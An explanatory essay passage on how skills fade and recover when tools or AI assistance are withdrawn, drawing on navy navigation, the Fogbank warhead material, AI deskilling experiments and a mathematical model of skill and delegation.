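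The link may arise because people with a poor sense of direction use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot reply that heavy users did not rate their sense of direction any lower, but in their data these ratings were a bad guide to ability. People who thought they had a good sense of direction learned the first maze faster but did slightly worse once the paths were re-paired, and in the other maze the ratings did not predict performance. *How is GPS used?*, a later paper on navigation and spatial ability, also treats the direction of causation as unresolved. Dahmani and Bohbot did not ask the drivers to give up GPS for a few months, so their study cannot show whether the ability would return.

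### A navy that stopped teaching the stars

Navigators can fix a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant and using an almanac and tables. The US Naval Academy taught midshipmen to do this for more than a century. According to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015), the Academy cut the required course in 1998, when GPS could already place a ship within feet, and the Navy ended all training in the fleet in 2006. In the Academy's own account, *Charting a New Course*, Arneson (2015) says the Academy removed the subject in 2006. Both 1998 and 2006 may be right for the Academy, since some lessons continued after the course ended.

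For about ten years, new officers arrived who had never learned celestial navigation. More practice could not have helped them, because they had no earlier skill to restore. This was never-skilling across an institution. The decision that led to it was reasonable, since a skilled navigator with a sextant can get within only about a mile and a half of the true position, which is far worse than GPS, and midshipmen hated the calculations.

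The Navy went back to teaching celestial navigation mainly because it feared cyber attacks on GPS and had no backup. It resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for midshipmen in 2015, and planned to add enlisted sailors the following year. Restarting was fairly easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, and one of its instructors shared his materials. The Naval Academy had also kept its sextants, and a standard textbook still covered the method.

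The instruction restored in 2015 was only three hours of theory in an existing course, however, which Military Times notes would not make midshipmen skilled with a sextant. Arneson adds that nearly 600 midshipmen also encounter the subject on summer cruises. Neither account reports a test of whether graduates could find their position without satellite navigation, so they show that the Navy resumed the teaching but not how much of the skill it recovered.

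The Navy might not have had outside help in 2015. In the early 1980s a retired Navy captain, Terry Carraway, founded a group to keep in touch with people who had taught celestial navigation, in case the country ever had to shut GPS down. The group had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002. Carraway later explained that the old navigators had died. If every academy had made the same decision as the Navy in the 1990s, the instructors who helped in 2015 would have been much harder to find.

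### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, needed more to refurbish the W76 and extend its life.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with production experience had retired or left. The factory was gone except for a pilot plant that could make small test quantities.

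The agency knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new factory early, giving staff two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, staff would experiment in the pilot plant, and the agency would consider developing a substitute that was easier to make.

Each part of the plan went wrong. The factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and the delay halved the time for relearning. The agency moved money from the pilot plant to other weapons programmes, so staff experimented less than planned. The agency also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned staff not to assume that they could repeat something just because they had done it once.

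In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to reviving work on the substitute, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay. That excludes what the agency had always expected to spend on relearning.

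Part of the technical trouble in remaking Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, was that the new version was too pure. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, according to which staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. The warhead needed an impurity found in the original material to work as intended, so staff had to change the process to put it back. They could apparently follow the surviving records and still miss something essential.

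People disagree about whether Fogbank shows a loss of expertise. In one article, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that it doesn't, and reads the GAO report as evidence of terrible management. The audit supports this view, because the year's delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the year's delay in the programme. But the factory had to open early only because people needed time to relearn the process, so bad management delayed the programme partly because the know-how had been lost. In answers the Center published, the agency says that retirements had complicated the task and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

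Better records might have helped. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made plutonium cores for warheads until 1989 and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, documented everything. After it closed, the documents went into a vault, where people nearly forgot them. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) publication, they now help staff make better decisions. That is the laboratory's own assessment, and staff could use the files only because somebody remembered they existed.

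### Knowledge that dies with people

Records also leave out tacit knowledge, which Ritchie considers especially vulnerable. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast tacit knowledge with *explicit knowledge*, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy in documents. A cook may know by feel when dough is ready, but someone who has only the recipe has to learn this by spoiling a few loaves.

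In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that making a nuclear bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If design work stopped and the designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, contrary to a common claim about disarmament. A later generation would have to go through something like invention again, with failures along the way.

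Most later nuclear programmes took longer than the American wartime one, even though everyone knew by then that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union had spies' reports on the American design and still needed about four years. These cases suggest that missing know-how slowed the later programmes, but it can explain only part of the delay, because they also had less money, fewer scientists or less uranium.

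An article in The Independent argues that people could reinvent nuclear weapons after disarmament, but with much more difficulty than is commonly thought. Anyone trying would know that it can be done, and would have the published physics and any surviving documents. Fogbank fits this prediction quite well. The agency had a working warhead, some records and a pilot plant, and it still took eight years to get from the decision to restart production to a certified process.

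### When the old way no longer fits

A skilled person with the right tools may still be unable to do the work if the systems it depends on have changed. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration used to run roughly 900 beacons of the kind used in the 747 experiment, but it has been shutting down about a third of them because most aircraft now navigate by satellite. Even a pilot who practises every week cannot navigate by a beacon that has been shut down. The agency is deliberately paying to keep the rest so that an aircraft that loses GPS can still reach a suitable airport.

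Rules can change as well as equipment. Even with the original staff, the warhead agency could not simply have rebuilt its 1980s Fogbank factory, because the new one had to meet stricter safety requirements, including equipment that could withstand earthquakes. Ideas of what a job involves also change. In *Maintaining basic skills while managing change*, McKenney, who co-chaired an American working group on cockpit automation, observes that people now describe skills once typical of pilots as "basic or reversionary", meaning skills to fall back on. Training managers can more easily cut hours for a fallback skill than for one they regard as the job itself.

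Losing a skill or technology often does no harm. *Wasting Assets*, MacKenzie's essay in the London Review of Books, describes obsolescence as the most common way for technologies to disappear, because either nobody needs the task done any more or a better way of doing it comes along. In those cases few people will want the old capacity back.

### Tasmania

A whole society might also lose skills without any machine taking them over. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand people living there had a much simpler set of tools than their neighbours across the strait. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate fish, and that both disappear from the record within the last four thousand years or so.

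In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in which learners copy the most skilled person they can find. Most end up slightly worse than their model because difficult skills are hard to copy, but occasionally someone does better through luck or insight. A large population produces enough of these improvements to make up for the errors, but a small and isolated one may not. Its hardest skills then get a little worse each generation until only versions that are easy to copy remain. On this account, skills can decline because fewer people are learning from one another, even if everyone is as clever and diligent as before.

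Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools may have suited the way they lived. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment, and on how risky it makes getting food, than on the size of their population. People who could get enough food in other ways had little reason to keep making fishing gear.

The archaeology can show that Tasmanians stopped fishing, but it is much weaker evidence that they could not have started again. Henrich's mechanism is plausible and would apply to any profession that shrinks to a handful of people, but Tasmania is uncertain evidence for it.

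### Quick and slow recovery

The Navy could restart its lessons with an instructor's borrowed materials and a cupboard of sextants, while the warhead agency needed eight years and a new factory. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Navy was restoring introductory lessons and the agency had to make a working product. Still, several differences between the cases probably affected how fast people could recover.

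The most important factor was whether anybody still did the work. The Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, so the Navy could learn it from instructors there, including the parts that no textbook covers. But no other factory was making Fogbank. This also explains why individual pilots are in a better position than either institution. A rusty pilot has flown by hand before and can go back to an instructor who does it regularly.

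Recovery also depended on equipment. A sextant cost about $1,500 and can be stored for decades. The Fogbank plant was expensive to maintain and the United States had no use for it in the 1990s, so dismantling it made sense at the time. Spending money before the need became urgent could have made up for some of the loss, but the agency struggled to protect that money while other programmes had more immediate problems.

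Learners also need to find out when they are wrong. A midshipman who takes a star sight can compare the result with GPS within a minute, so GPS now helps to teach the skill it displaced. The warhead agency could not check new Fogbank in a nuclear test, because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons underground. The Navy preferred Fogbank to a substitute because the original had been through those tests. The safest course was to match the old material closely, including an impurity that nobody would have thought to add.

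Here the benefits office looks more like the warhead agency than the Navy, even though its equipment is just desks and paper. It can print the eligibility rules in an afternoon, but no instrument can show a trainee that she has misjudged a claim. She could compare her answer with the AI system's, but the office wants trained people partly to catch the system's errors. She therefore needs a colleague who can judge the claim independently, and the office has two who still do this regularly.

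## What happens when people and organisations lose access to AI

The skills described in the last section faded over years or decades. AI assistants such as ChatGPT have been widely used only since late 2022, so most of the evidence about losing them comes from shorter studies. Researchers take the AI away after minutes or months of use, then measure people's *unaided performance*, meaning how well they do the task alone.

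A low unaided score can have different causes. Suppose the benefits office's system breaks, and that day two caseworkers each decide 60 out of 100 practice claims correctly. After three weeks of working by hand, one gets 90 right and the other still gets 60. The one who improved was only out of practice. Whether the office can take the work back depends mostly on the later scores, but most of the studies below report something closer to the first-day scores.

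A drop from people's own earlier scores suggests deskilling, but a gap between newcomers and colleagues who trained without AI may only mean that the newcomers never learned the skill (never-skilling).

### Learning with an AI that can do the work

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 school students received different kinds of help while practising mathematics. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises the results. Students with a standard ChatGPT interface earned practice grades 48% higher than students who practised without AI, but their grades on exams without AI were 17% lower. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought the ChatGPT group was ahead. Students who used an AI tutor that gave hints also earned higher practice grades, and they did no worse in the exams than students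 who had practised without AI.

The students with the open chatbot had learned less than their classmates, but they had probably not become worse at mathematics. This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among programmers. They gave 52 people two short tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant, which would write the complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and took a quiz on Trio immediately afterwards, without AI.

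The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme hosted the research, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI had more practice at this because they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out the causes themselves.

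Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people using the assistant. Four people had it write everything, finished fastest, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their errors, were the slowest and averaged 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%, about the same as the programmers without AI, and took only a few minutes longer than those who had delegated everything. Two people had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and averaged 86%.

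These groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more. Participants also earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, which gave them less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for work. But Shen and Tamkin expect newer AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user, to reduce learning further.

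The session took about an hour. A programmer who did badly on the quiz could presumably read the manual that evening and catch up, but Shen and Tamkin did not test this.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop in unaided performance after about ten minutes with an AI, which is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. The researchers recruited adults online and gave them 12 fraction problems. Some had an assistant in a sidebar that already held the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

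People who had used the AI solved 57% of those last problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%. There was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions at all. But people with the AI could solve three problems without knowing any arithmetic. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. The remaining people without AI were therefore probably better at fractions from the start than the remaining people with it.

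In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, everyone took a short test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Six percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the effect for arithmetic than 17. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap, 76% against 89%. People who had used the AI skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others.

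In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had the AI. The groups had scored similarly on the opening test, though participants had again chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing a machine answer in seconds makes ordinary effort feel slow. A simpler explanation is that people without AI had also just practised on every earlier problem and seen their mistakes corrected. Either way, low scores may reflect unwillingness as much as inability. Someone who skips a fraction problem when paid a flat fee of a few dollars might well work it out to check a wage slip, and a caseworker with claimants waiting has more reason to persist than an online participant. Because the test came immediately, the experiments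 cannot show whether any reluctance lasts until the next day.

A small MIT study has attracted more attention than these, perhaps because it measured brain activity. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had people write essays with or without a language model (described in Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*). Those who used the model showed weaker connectivity between parts of the brain and remembered less of what they had written. They still did worse when asked to write alone, which Kosmyna and colleagues call "cognitive debt".

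The brain measurements are easy to over-interpret. We would expect people who do less of the writing to show less writing-related brain activity and to remember less of the text, even if their ability is unharmed. The later unaided essays are more relevant, but they only measure performance soon after the help stopped.

### Experienced doctors after three months

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) could look for a loss of skill because the doctors they studied already knew how to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors were endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that points out possible growths on the screen during the examination, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

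*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI software arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a likely range of 1.6 to 10.5. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The doctors were experienced, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that each had done more than 2,000 examinations.

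The centres did not assign patients to the software at random, so those examined without it may have differed from earlier patients. A difference in age, for instance, would affect the results, because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients over 60 as in younger ones, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in detection, but they could not rule out other differences between patients or an effect of the season.

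They were also surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. We would expect this if some of those centres had, by chance, had a good three months beforehand and then returned to normal. Such a return to normal does not by itself explain the overall fall, because centres that had a bad three months should have improved in the same way.

The doctors had never stopped working unaided. In the later period, each did an average of about 34 examinations without the software, or two or three a week. That makes lack of practice a less likely explanation and a change of habit a more likely one. A doctor used to seeing a marker beside each suspicious spot may search the screen less carefully when the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues write of an effect on "endoscopist behaviour". Such a habit might disappear within weeks of switching the software off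 for good, but the study ended while the centres were still using it.

### When the benefit outlasts the tool

The most encouraging evidence comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant to one group after another. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. With it, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled improved most.

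Yao reports that agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, perhaps by seeing and remembering how a good agent would answer a common complaint.

An outage is a useful test because it surprises people during their normal work rather than in a quiz. But agents also get faster with experience. In the main results, the gradual introduction of the assistant helps account for this, since agents still waiting for it show how much people improve without it. The study also covers only text chats at one company, where many questions recur. Handling familiar complaints faster may not mean that agents can work out problems new to both them and the AI.

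In 2026, David Autor of MIT and six Google researchers tested more difficult work with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, lawyers with an AI drafting tool wrote better drafts than those without it after both ten and 90 days. The lawyers later reviewed a patent application without AI.

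The Signal, a newsletter on AI, reports that lawyers who had used the tool did 0.32 standard deviations better on this unaided review than those who had not. Among senior lawyers, the advantage was 0.45 standard deviations, enough to put the average senior lawyer who had used the tool ahead of about two-thirds of those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers think that AI helped some juniors learn faster, while others relied on it instead of learning.

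Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the experiment, and those who got on well with it may have been more likely to stay. Google paid for the work, and the firms already drafted patents for Google. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, the experiment is one of the few to follow professionals for months and then take the AI away, and it found an average gain.

An experiment with law students at the University of Minnesota also surprised the researchers. Bednar and colleagues had one group summarise a set of legal sources with AI and another group do so without it. Both groups then applied the material to a client's problem without AI. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* reports that 91 students took part. In National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, the researchers say they had thought the AI users might do worse on the second task, but the AI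 users did better.

They explain that the AI users had a better summary to build on. That makes the result less relevant to a loss of access, because the students had lost the AI but kept the benefit of its work. A benefits caseworker who opens a new claim on the day the system fails has no earlier AI work to build on. When the students later used AI to revise their memos, many of those who had written strong ones made them worse.

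In some other studies, using AI neither improved nor weakened people's own skills. Wu and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, found that people wrote better Facebook posts and performance reviews with AI but did no better when they next wrote alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same among consultants without technical training who did data science with AI, and compared the tool to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while it is worn. That is fine as long as nobody assumes these people can do the same work without AI.

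### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how long people had the AI, what they did afterwards, and whom the researchers compared them with.

| Study | People | Time with AI | Result without AI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 school students | Practice sessions | Exam grades 17% lower with an open chatbot; no loss with a tutor | Students who practised without AI |
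| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Up to 35 minutes | About 50% on a quiz, against 67% | Programmers without AI |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | Part of a 15-minute session | 71% of problems solved, against 77% | Adults without AI |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 endoscopists | Up to three months | Adenomas found in 22.4% of examinations, against 28.4% | The same doctors earlier |
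| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | About 5,000 service agents | Months | Faster chats during outages | The agents' speed before they had AI |
| Autor and colleagues | 133 patent lawyers | Three months | Better reviews, mainly from senior lawyers | Lawyers without AI |
| Bednar and colleagues | 91 law students | One task | Better answers on the next task | Students without AI |

Much seems to depend on whether people kept doing the part of the work that teaches the skill. In Bastani and colleagues' study, both the open chatbot and the tutor offered students help, but only the chatbot would do the problem for them. (Liu and colleagues more cautiously say that the tutor only partly reduced the harm.) The service agents still had to read each suggestion, decide whether it fitted, and deal with the customer.

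Yao cites a 2023 study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Serious contests ban computers, so these ratings measure unaided skill. In training, the computer replaced a human opponent, and the player still had to find every move.

A better AI may make people less inclined to do this work. Yao describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to its judgement, and stopped improving. The same could happen in the benefits office, where caseworkers stopped checking decisions because they had found so few errors.

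Prior skill also matters, but it does not reliably protect people. The senior patent lawyers gained more than the juniors, probably because they could tell a good suggestion from a bad one and learn from both. The endoscopists were just as experienced in their own field, but they got worse. This may be because the lawyers had to judge a finished draft, which encouraged them to be critical, while the endoscopists had to keep watching a screen for something that might not be there. This is a guess based on two studies that differ in many other ways.

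Yao's own research looks at years of practice instead of minutes. Codeforces is a website where people practise programming problems and compete, and it does not effectively prevent them from using AI. Yao followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. The data do not record who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

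After ChatGPT appeared, most users who showed more of these traces improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the traces went with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. But Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had also reached elite contests that prohibit AI. Among those who took up programming in the AI era, a stronger shift towards these habits went with better team scores at one of these contests, though that result could be due to chance.

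Yao suggests that some people use AI to avoid practice while others use it to practise better, and that contests without AI select for the second group. This is plausible, but good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt without help. The study is most useful as a warning that two people with identical practice records can have quite different skills, and a manager would need to test them without AI to find out who is more skilled.

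### Whether the ability comes back

None of the studies in the table measured recovery after renewed practice. Researchers gave people a quiz, an exam or another task without AI, or recorded what happened during outages, but they did not then have people work unaided for several weeks and test them again. Budzyń and colleagues came closest to observing unaided practice over time, but their endoscopists kept going back to AI between unaided examinations.

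Liu and colleagues mention an experiment suggesting that the effect can outlast the session. Undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse later (Barcaui, 2025). This bears on how long a deficit lasts when people do nothing about it, but it is little evidence of how fast they could make it up if they tried. A student who failed to learn something in March will usually still not know it in May, even if she could learn it quickly.

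Margondai and colleagues theorise that a person needs two things to take over from an AI. The first is to be actively deciding rather than passively receiving answers. People can return to this state within minutes or hours, for example by working with the AI's suggestions hidden. The second is the underlying competence, which fades over weeks to years and comes back only with sustained practice. A caseworker who turns the system off and reads a file closely has met the first need, but that will not be enough if she has forgotten how to treat irregular income.

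The same theory predicts that people who lose a skill through relying on AI will relearn it faster than they first learned it, as Ebbinghaus did with his syllables. Margondai and colleagues worry more about the delay before the skill returns. An endoscopist who would regain their skill after a month of practice may still miss an adenoma today, and pilots who have to navigate without their computer have even less time to relearn. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence so far is suggestive, since much of it is correlational or not yet peer-reviewed.

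Liu and colleagues go further and warn that the effects they found will be difficult to reverse if they accumulate over years. This is a conjecture, because their experiments lasted about 15 minutes and did not test whether the effects could be reversed. The results are equally consistent with a reluctance that soon wears off.

A proper test would be to switch off the detection software in half of a group of hospitals for three months and record the detection rate every week. A quick return to 28% would suggest that the doctors had only changed their habits, while a rate that stayed at 22% would be much more worrying. Patients in the hospitals without the software might get worse examinations during the test, though how much worse is unclear. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports a prospective trial in Norway, notes that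 earlier randomised trials led doctors to expect the software to raise detection, but that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this.

### An outage and a withdrawal

How well an organisation copes with losing AI depends on whether it still has the people to do the work, as well as on how well each of them works without it. The customer service company had kept all its agents, who talked to every customer themselves. When the assistant failed, they could carry on, and only their speed was in doubt. The benefits office has lost most of the people who used to do the work.

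Suppose 120 claims arrive each working day. The original sixty caseworkers each decided two a day, which was just enough to keep up. If the system fails for two days, 240 claims wait until it comes back and clears them. Nobody has to remember how to decide a claim, and most claimants hardly notice.

Suppose the supplier withdraws the system and the office needs three months to find another. The office receives 7,200 claims in those sixty working days. Two of the sixteen veterans are busy with appeals. If the other fourteen work at their old speed from the first morning, they decide 1,680 claims, leaving more than three-quarters undecided. The director can learn from studies of individuals whether those fourteen people would be fast and accurate, but she also has to work out how many people she would need.

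An office should prepare differently for short and long outages. For a two-day outage, it needs a way to identify the few claimants who would lose their homes that week and an experienced member of staff to decide their claims by hand. For a three-month outage, it needs a second supplier or trained people from elsewhere. An office that has come through several short outages may therefore feel more secure than it is.

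Staff may also keep using AI after their employer stops. Before their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin ran pilots in which some participants were told not to use AI. In the first pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway, copying the task instructions into a chatbot and pasting back the result. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem only by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens.

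These were paid online workers with little to lose, whereas caseworkers would risk their jobs. But the temptation to use AI anyway would be stronger in an office with thousands of claims waiting. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's bank statements into a chatbot on her phone creates a privacy problem and makes the office look more capable without AI than it is. A director who tests how staff manage for a week without the system would need to make sure they weren't using other AI tools.

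### Fewer beginners

An organisation can also lose capacity because newcomers no longer learn the work, as in the benefits office after it dropped its training course.

Surgery provides an example that predates generative AI. Yao describes Beane's research on robotic surgery, in which an expert controls the operation from a console. Surgeons needed less help from trainees, who therefore lost much of the work through which they used to learn. The usual ways of learning stopped working, and some trainees had to invent their own.

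Lawyers now worry that AI will make it harder to train juniors. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reports that large American firms depend on junior lawyers who learn on the job, and that AI is taking over some of the work they learn from. Firms are also trying to build their senior lawyers' knowledge into AI tools. A junior who would have learned what matters in a contract by reading two hundred of them needs another way to learn it if software reads them instead.

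The 100 largest American law firms also hired 22% fewer new graduates in 2025 than the year before (4,613, down from 5,917), according to figures from the research company Firm Prospects reported in Realtid's *Var tredje junior jurist rädd att förlora jobbet till AI*. The article cites a Bloomberg Law survey in which 36% of junior lawyers feared that AI would replace their jobs, compared with 16% of partners.

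AI could have caused the fall, but there are other explanations. Large American firms usually choose most of their graduates about two years ahead, through summer placements, so they made many of the decisions behind the 2025 figure around 2023, when few could have known what AI would do for them. Firms also hire fewer graduates when they expect less business, and 2024 may have been an unusually good year. One year's change is not enough to separate these causes. Hiring barely changed at some firms, including Baker Botts, which took on 84 new junior lawyers in the latest year and 86 the year before.

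Firms have also turned to recruiting junior lawyers from one another, and nearly half of those they hired in 2025 came from another firm. This makes sense for each firm because another firm has paid for the training, but it cannot work for all of them at once, just as benefits offices cannot all rely on one another's trainers. A firm that can hire trained lawyers may not notice a shortage until other firms stop training them.

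Evidence from other professions is patchier. The Signal, a newsletter, cites Hardman's count of 379 advertised jobs in staff training and development, only 1% of them for juniors, as a sign that entry-level jobs have largely disappeared. A single count cannot show a decline, because the field may never have had many junior posts.

AI may also help beginners, if employers still hire them. The newest agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study improved most, kept some of the improvement during outages, and were less likely to quit. An employer could conclude that novices are now a better investment, or might hire fewer agents because each one handles more chats.

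The number of beginners is an imperfect guide to how many skilled people there will be later. A profession that hires 22% fewer graduates but trains them well will be smaller but still able to do its work and teach others, while one that hires as many as ever may be in more trouble if they spend their first years approving what AI has written. Realtid notes that junior lawyers already do much of the checking of AI output. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that checking is a hard task for beginners, since the programmers who learned with AI were weakest at finding errors. A firm could test whether its junior lawyers are learning to check work by giving those in their third year a contract to review without AI and comparing them with lawyers who trained before it arrived.

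## Mathematical models of skill loss and recovery

Without measurements of recovery, several researchers have written equations for how skill and reliance on AI might change together. The director of the benefits office could not use them to predict how long her caseworkers would need to regain their skills, because nobody knows the right numbers to put in. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions make skill loss permanent and which only make people unlikely to reverse it.

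### How skill and delegation affect each other

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does many similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI. The person's skill, s, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The person delegates a share d of the tasks, and the AI has a fixed skill a. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − Δ × d × s]

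rate of change of d = κ × d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − d)(1 − s) represents learning. People learn from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn more when they still make many mistakes. The term Δ × d × s represents decay, which grows with the share of tasks delegated (d) and with current skill (s). Δ sets the strength of decay relative to learning.

Suppose Δ is 2 and a caseworker has a skill of 0.5. If she delegates a fifth of her claims, learning contributes 0.4 and decay subtracts 0.2, so her skill improves. If she delegates half, learning contributes 0.25 and decay subtracts 0.5, so her skill declines. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for mathematical reasons and do not claim that people learn exactly this way.

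In the second equation, (1 − s)² measures how badly the person does alone and (1 − a)² how badly the AI does. People delegate more while the AI does better than they do, and less once it does worse. The parameter κ sets how quickly they change how much they delegate.

If people delegated a fixed share of tasks, their skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. With Δ at 2, someone who always delegated half would end up with a skill of one third. But in the model, people who delegate more become less skilled, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate even more. People who delegate little become more skilled and have less reason to use the AI. The model therefore has two stable end states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation.

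A curve divides the starting points that lead to one end state from those that lead to the other. It passes through a *saddle point*, where neither skill nor delegation changes but a small push can send a person towards either end. At the saddle point, the person's skill equals the AI's skill, a, and the share delegated is (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δ × a). With Δ = 2 and a = 0.5, that share is 1/3. A caseworker with a skill of 0.5 will then eventually master the work if she starts by delegating 30% of her claims, but will lose the skill altogether if she starts at 36%.

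If the AI's skill is 0.9, the saddle point moves to skill 0.9 and delegation of about 0.05. The dividing curve never falls as skill rises, so anyone less skilled than this AI who delegates more than about one task in nineteen will end up with no skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI always enlarges the set of starting points that lead to this outcome. An upgrade could therefore put a caseworker who is safe with this year's system on course to lose her skill, even if she hasn't changed her habits.

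They also prove that people who start out less skilled than the AI may do better work with it at first, but eventually do worse than if they had never had it. This depends on the generous assumption that everyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. Many caseworkers might never overtake a good one. The eventual difference can also be small. A person who delegates everything to an AI with a skill of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.01, on a scale where the worst possible is 1, so their work is still good, although they could not do it alone.

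### If people have to stop

If the director bans the system, delegation is zero and the first equation becomes s(1 − s)², which is positive for any skill between 0 and 1. Skill therefore recovers from any positive level. Getting back to 0.5 takes about 3.1 units of time from a skill of 0.1, and about 5.6 units from 0.01. Huang and Vishnoi rescaled time to simplify the equations, so converting these units into weeks or years requires measuring how fast people learn.

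In this model people can go back to working without the AI, but they don't choose to. The AI does better than they do at every moment, so they get better results today by continuing to use it. This resembles lock-in, but it can happen without anyone having spent money on new forms or given up a floor of the building.

A ban may achieve little if it ends too soon. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.9 and the staff go back to delegating a tenth of their claims when the ban ends. If their skill has not yet passed the AI's, it will fall again. Rising from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 13 units of time, more than four times as long as rising from 0.1 to 0.5, because people near mastery make few mistakes to learn from.

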